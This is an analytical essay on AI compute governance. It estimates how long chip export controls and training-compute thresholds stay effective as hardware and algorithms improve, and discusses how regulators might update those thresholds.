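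An error in G matters less than an error in the growth rate. If the true gap is twice the estimate, the date moves by only nine months. But the 23.6-fold gap would last 1.8 years if growth continued at the 2023 rate of 6-fold a year, and almost eight years if growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July.

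### Chips and money

The 2.5-fold rate is too high for a buyer who can get only one type of chip. World sales grew partly because chips became faster, but a company restricted to H20s can only buy more of them. In the leading AI supercomputers, the number of chips grew 1.6-fold a year and the hardware cost grew 1.9-fold.

The table applies the formula to each resource. For spending, it uses the separate gaps in TPP per dollar from Del Sozzo and colleagues, because a weaker chip also costs less.

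| What has to grow | Growth per year | Gap with the H20 | Years | Gap with the H200 | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total computing power | 2.5× | 23.6× | 3.45 | 3.54× | 1.4 |
| Number of chips | 1.6× | 23.6× | 6.7 | 3.54× | 2.7 |
| Spending on chips | 1.9× | 5.16× | 2.6 | 2.57× | 1.5 |

The limit holds until a buyer has both enough chips and enough money. Here, getting enough chips takes longer, at 6.7 years with the H20 and 2.7 years with the H200.

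The cost gaps are rough estimates. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to approximate the B300's price from that of a larger system. They also used launch prices, which leave out the 25% of H200 revenue that the US government collects. If Nvidia passed the whole fee on to buyers, the H200's price would rise by a third, the gap would grow from 2.57 to about 3.4, and closing it would take 1.9 years instead of 1.5.

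Chip prices also leave out the cost of running the chips. Matching one B300 takes 3.54 H200s, which together can draw about 2,480 watts, compared with 1,400 for the B300. A buyer of H200s therefore needs 1.8 times as much electricity, as well as more servers and network equipment.

### When the leaders keep growing

These are the earliest dates for catching up through hardware. The estimates assume that chips, power and money can all grow at the stated rates, and that the leaders make no further progress.

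Rubin shows how much the second assumption matters. Its TPP is 2.5 times the B300's. A company that spent a year increasing its stock of H20s 2.5-fold would find itself as far behind a competitor that had replaced its B300s with Rubins as it was at the start. If the leaders' compute grows f-fold a year, the formula becomes:

**years to catch up = ln G ÷ (ln g − ln f)**

Suppose the leaders grow 2.5-fold a year and the restricted developer manages 3-fold. The 3.54-fold gap then takes 6.9 years to close, and the 23.6-fold gap takes 17 years. The gap stays the same if both grow equally fast and widens if the leaders grow faster.

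Which formula to use depends on the purpose of the limit. A government that wants to delay a particular capability, such as helping to design a weapon, should measure the gap to the compute that capability requires, because the capability is just as dangerous after the leaders have advanced beyond it. If the goal is to preserve a lead, the government should use the version with f.

The leaders' models have recently been improving faster than before, at least by one measure. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the loss OpenAI published for 13 of its models, which measures how badly each model predicts a set of text from OpenAI's own code before any reinforcement learning. This loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. The evaluation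 group METR, which published the analysis, puts the acceleration at four to ten times, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The models' measured capabilities have not sped up as much.

### Ordinary hardware reaches the threshold

A limit can also fail while the gap stays open, because a fixed threshold covers more ordinary hardware every year, eventually including products that nobody meant to control. A chip with a TPP of 480, for example, has a tenth of the 4,800 at which US export rules require a licence. If its successors improve by 62% a year, as Nvidia's data-centre chips have, they will reach the threshold in 4.8 years. At the 36% a year that Epoch AI found for a broader range of hardware, they will take 7.5 years.

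Training thresholds have the same problem. At the 2024 rental price of $3.50 an hour for an H100 and 40% utilisation, a training run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $25 million. If rental prices fall 1.49-fold a year, the rate at which chip performance per dollar has been improving, the same run will cost about $3.3 million five years later. Many more companies could then afford to cross the threshold.

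David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, raised this objection to a proposed federal safety threshold of 10²⁵ operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he thinks the threshold could burden smaller developers and so help the large laboratories. He put the leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations, 100 times the threshold.

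### The restricted party gathers more chips

When comparing two countries, G should be the ratio of their total computing power rather than the gap between two chips, because one country may own many more chips than the other.

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world total at about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation. That gives the five companies about 11.4 million and everyone else, including China, about 4.6 million. Even if China had owned the entire remainder, the five would have had 2.4 times as much.

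China's real total was probably much smaller. Huawei's 812,000 cards shipped in 2025 had the computing power of at most 640,000 H100s. If the 2.2 million Nvidia cards shipped in China that year were all H20s, they added the equivalent of about 330,000 more. Together they equal just under a million H100s, about a twelfth of what the five American companies held. This count leaves out older chips, smuggled chips and those from other Chinese manufacturers, so the true gap is between 2.4-fold and 12-fold. If its computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, China would reach the American companies' 2025 total in one to 2.7 years.

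Chip ownership is also an imperfect guide to who uses the chips. Chinese companies can rent American-owned chips in third countries, and the new US limit on such rentals has been in force only since November 2026. A restricted developer that can rent chips doesn't have to wait for domestic factories to catch up.

### The same capability needs less compute

A limit measured in chips or operations also weakens when developers learn to do more with the same hardware. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. It might come from filtering the training data better, or from a change in the design of the network. If the compute needed falls by a factor of a each year, a developer reaches a fixed level sooner:

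**years = ln G ÷ (ln g + ln a)**

Suppose, for illustration, that efficiency improves 3-fold a year while compute grows 2.5-fold a year. The 23.6-fold gap then lasts 1.6 years, compared with 3.45 years with compute growth alone, and the 3.54-fold gap lasts less than eight months.

A developer can make progress this way without adding any chips. Under the November rule, a Chinese company can rent 757 H200s, which can perform 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, a forty-third of 10²⁶. If efficiency tripled every year, then after about 3.4 years the same chips could train a model as good as today's 10²⁶-operation models in 90 days.

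Efficiency also helps the leaders, though. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an "access effect", which lowers the cost of reaching a given performance, from a "performance effect", which raises the performance a given budget can achieve. In the paper's model, the developer with the most compute reaches a new capability first. Others reach it as efficiency improves, but by then the leader has moved well beyond it.

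Suppose a capability now takes 10²⁷ operations. A leader with that much compute can reach it today. A developer with 10²⁶ has to wait until efficiency has improved tenfold, which takes 2.1 years if efficiency triples every year. By then, the leader can do with 10²⁷ operations what would take 10²⁸ with today's methods.

Under this argument, governments get some warning, since they can study a dangerous capability in the leaders' models before it spreads, but the capability still spreads. The argument assumes that new methods reach everyone, so a leader that keeps its methods secret can stay ahead for longer.

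### How much of the progress is algorithmic?

Kaplan argues that recent growth in capabilities has come mostly from algorithmic progress. His evidence includes the disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ operations to train.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on verifying compute. The post cites a clarification on X that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic did not reach it by leaving out that part of the training. One proposed agreement, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public, assuming that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. If much smaller clusters are enough, a secret project becomes easier and a pause in AI development can't last as long.

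Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that "most" of the models may not include the strongest ones. He guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that methods discovered since then would cut this to a third. Training an equally capable model would still take 10²⁶ operations, or about 32,000 H200s for 90 days, which would be hard to hide. Nesov doesn't have Anthropic's data, and he halved his estimate for an earlier Claude model after reading Kaplan's article.

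Other estimates also attribute most AI progress to algorithms. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay on the forum, attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of progress to a source other than larger training runs or more spending on data. Those shares are hard to reconcile with training compute that grows 5-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, a 60% share would require efficiency to improve at least 11-fold a year, and an 80% share would require more than 600-fold. If training compute has only doubled each year, the required improvements fall to 2.8-fold and 16-fold. Either compute has grown more slowly than outsiders think, as Kaplan's disclosure suggests, or the higher share is wrong.

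If efficiency tripled and compute grew 5-fold each year, compute would account for 59% of the progress. Some engineering work can count as either compute or efficiency. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that keeping utilisation steady on faster chips and larger clusters requires constant invention. An outsider who sees the same utilisation every year would attribute all the growth to compute and none to better software.

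Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so a limit on chips may slow algorithmic progress too. A developer with limited chips can copy published methods but will find fewer of its own.

### Do export controls last?

Del Sozzo and colleagues accept that controls make computing power harder and more expensive for rivals to get in the short term. They doubt that the gaps they measured will last, because a restricted country has a strong reason to develop alternatives and they see little evidence, current or historical, of such gaps persisting.

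Britain restricted exports of textile machinery and know-how during the first industrial revolution, but rival industries in the United States and continental Europe still obtained the technology, and Britain abolished the restrictions in the mid-nineteenth century. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite this example and conclude that a country is more likely to stay ahead by investing in new technology than by restricting exports. They also point to Chinese memory makers, which already produce HBM2 and planned to ship the newer HBM3 by 2026.

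Supporters of the controls can answer that the gap is growing several years after the first controls. By one estimate, Huawei's output will shrink further as a share of Nvidia's by 2027, and the five large American companies have been increasing their share of the world's compute. These trends don't prove that the controls caused the gap to grow, since Nvidia and its customers would have expanded anyway.

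The textile comparison is also weaker for chips than for designs. Once American mechanics could build a spinning machine, they no longer needed Britain. A Chinese engineer who knows how a B300 works still needs advanced lithography machines, high-bandwidth memory and a factory with a good yield to make one. China may learn to make all of these, but each takes years of practice, and the leading suppliers keep improving theirs.

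People disagree partly about how long a control has to last to be worthwhile. A restriction that holds for ten years is more than long enough if the purpose is to gain three years to develop safety measures, but not if it is to keep a technology from a rival permanently. The extra time helps only if someone uses it, and the controls also encourage the investment that will eventually make them ineffective.

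### Which way should a threshold move?

A regulator can update a threshold on a schedule, but must first decide what the updates should keep constant. The table starts with a training threshold of 10²⁵ operations and shows what that threshold would have to be after three years.

| What the threshold should keep covering | Change per year | Threshold after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Only the largest training runs | 5× higher | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
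| Runs above a fixed cost | 1.49× higher | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Models above a fixed level of capability | 3× lower (illustrative) | 3.7 × 10²³ |

Raising a compute threshold as the largest training runs grow exempts small developers, but it also exempts increasingly capable models. Regulators could instead lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, which would keep covering the same level of capability but soon apply to cheap, ordinary projects.

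The EU faces this choice now. Ansari (2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*) notes that the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is fixed, while the compute of leading training runs has doubled about every six months. The law allows updates but contains no formula for them. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ and review it regularly. After Kaplan's disclosure, raising it looks risky, because the higher threshold would miss most of the Claude models released in 2026.

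The dating formula also gives the interval between scheduled updates. If a threshold may drift from its target by at most a factor of k, the regulator has to revise it every ln k ÷ ln g years. The FP16 speed of Nvidia's best chips grows 69% a year, so a chip threshold that should stay within a factor of 2 of its target needs an update every 16 months. For training runs that grow 5-fold a year, the interval is five months, which is too short for most legislatures. They would have to delegate the task to an agency or write the growth rate into the law.

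BIS already uses a schedule for foundries, whose transistor limit for some chips rises in 2027 and again in 2029. In January 2026 it changed the export rules in one large step, raising the TPP at which it presumes refusal from 4,800 to 21,000. That increase equals 2.8 years of growth in Nvidia's best chips and came a little over three years after BIS first set the threshold.

### Thresholds tied to the leaders

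A threshold can also update automatically if the law defines it as a share of the best available hardware. Suppose an export rule allowed chips with up to a tenth of the TPP of the best American chip. The limit would have been 5,600 when the B300 was the best chip, and would rise to 14,000 with Rubin. The leaders' advantage per chip would stay the same, but Rubin's launch would let restricted buyers get chips 2.5 times as fast as before. Such a rule suits a government that wants to preserve a lead, but it doesn't delay restricted buyers from reaching a fixed level of capability.

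For training runs, the regulator would also have to know how much compute the leaders use. Sacks's figure of 10²⁷ operations is more than ten times the amount Anthropic gives for most of its 2026 models. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run could therefore be below 10²⁵ or at 10²⁶, depending on whose figure the regulator believed. The regulator would need confidential reports from the companies, including for models they have not released.

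### Several measures at once

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan explains that each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models' behaviour well enough. Better algorithms lower loss, just as more compute does, so a developer could not get around the limit by training more efficiently.

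However, loss doesn't capture the capabilities a model gains from reinforcement learning. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3, yet GPT-4.5 scored 137 and o3 scored 149. The companies measure loss on different text, and the index scores come from different test settings, so only the broad pattern is reliable. A limit on loss alone would encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns could make models less safe.

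Anthropic would instead test what a finished model can do and whether it can escape monitoring, and measure how much AI contributes to building its successors. Independent evaluators would have access to the companies' internal processes. These measures reflect the danger more directly than a count of operations does, but a regulator can apply most of them only after the model exists. Compute is still useful as an early trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts.

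Limits built into chips need the longest forecast. Ansari cites an estimate that hardware able to count and restrict operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If chip sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the industry would by then be selling 150 to 1,500 times as much computing power each quarter as it does now. Growth will probably slow before that, but nobody can choose the right limit so far ahead, so the chips would need a secure way for a regulator to change it later.

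### Limits on quantity

A cap on how many chips a buyer can add each year lasts much longer than a cap on the speed of each chip, because it prevents compounding. A buyer whose stock grows 2.5-fold a year has 23.6 times as much after 3.45 years. If that buyer could add only a fixed amount each year, accumulating 23.6 times the annual allowance would take 23.6 years, even if no chips wore out.

The cap has to apply to all buyers together, or new companies can each claim an allowance. It also has to limit computing power rather than the number of chips, because each generation of chips is more powerful. The US rule caps a product's shipments to China at half of its American shipments. It meets neither condition fully, because although it covers all Chinese buyers of that product, the limit rises with American demand and there is no combined limit across products.

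Better algorithms weaken even a strict cap. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, the buyer with a fixed yearly allowance would have the equivalent of 23.6 first-year allowances after about 2.2 years. To keep a given capability out of reach for longer, the government would have to shrink the allowance over time or make the buyer give up older chips.
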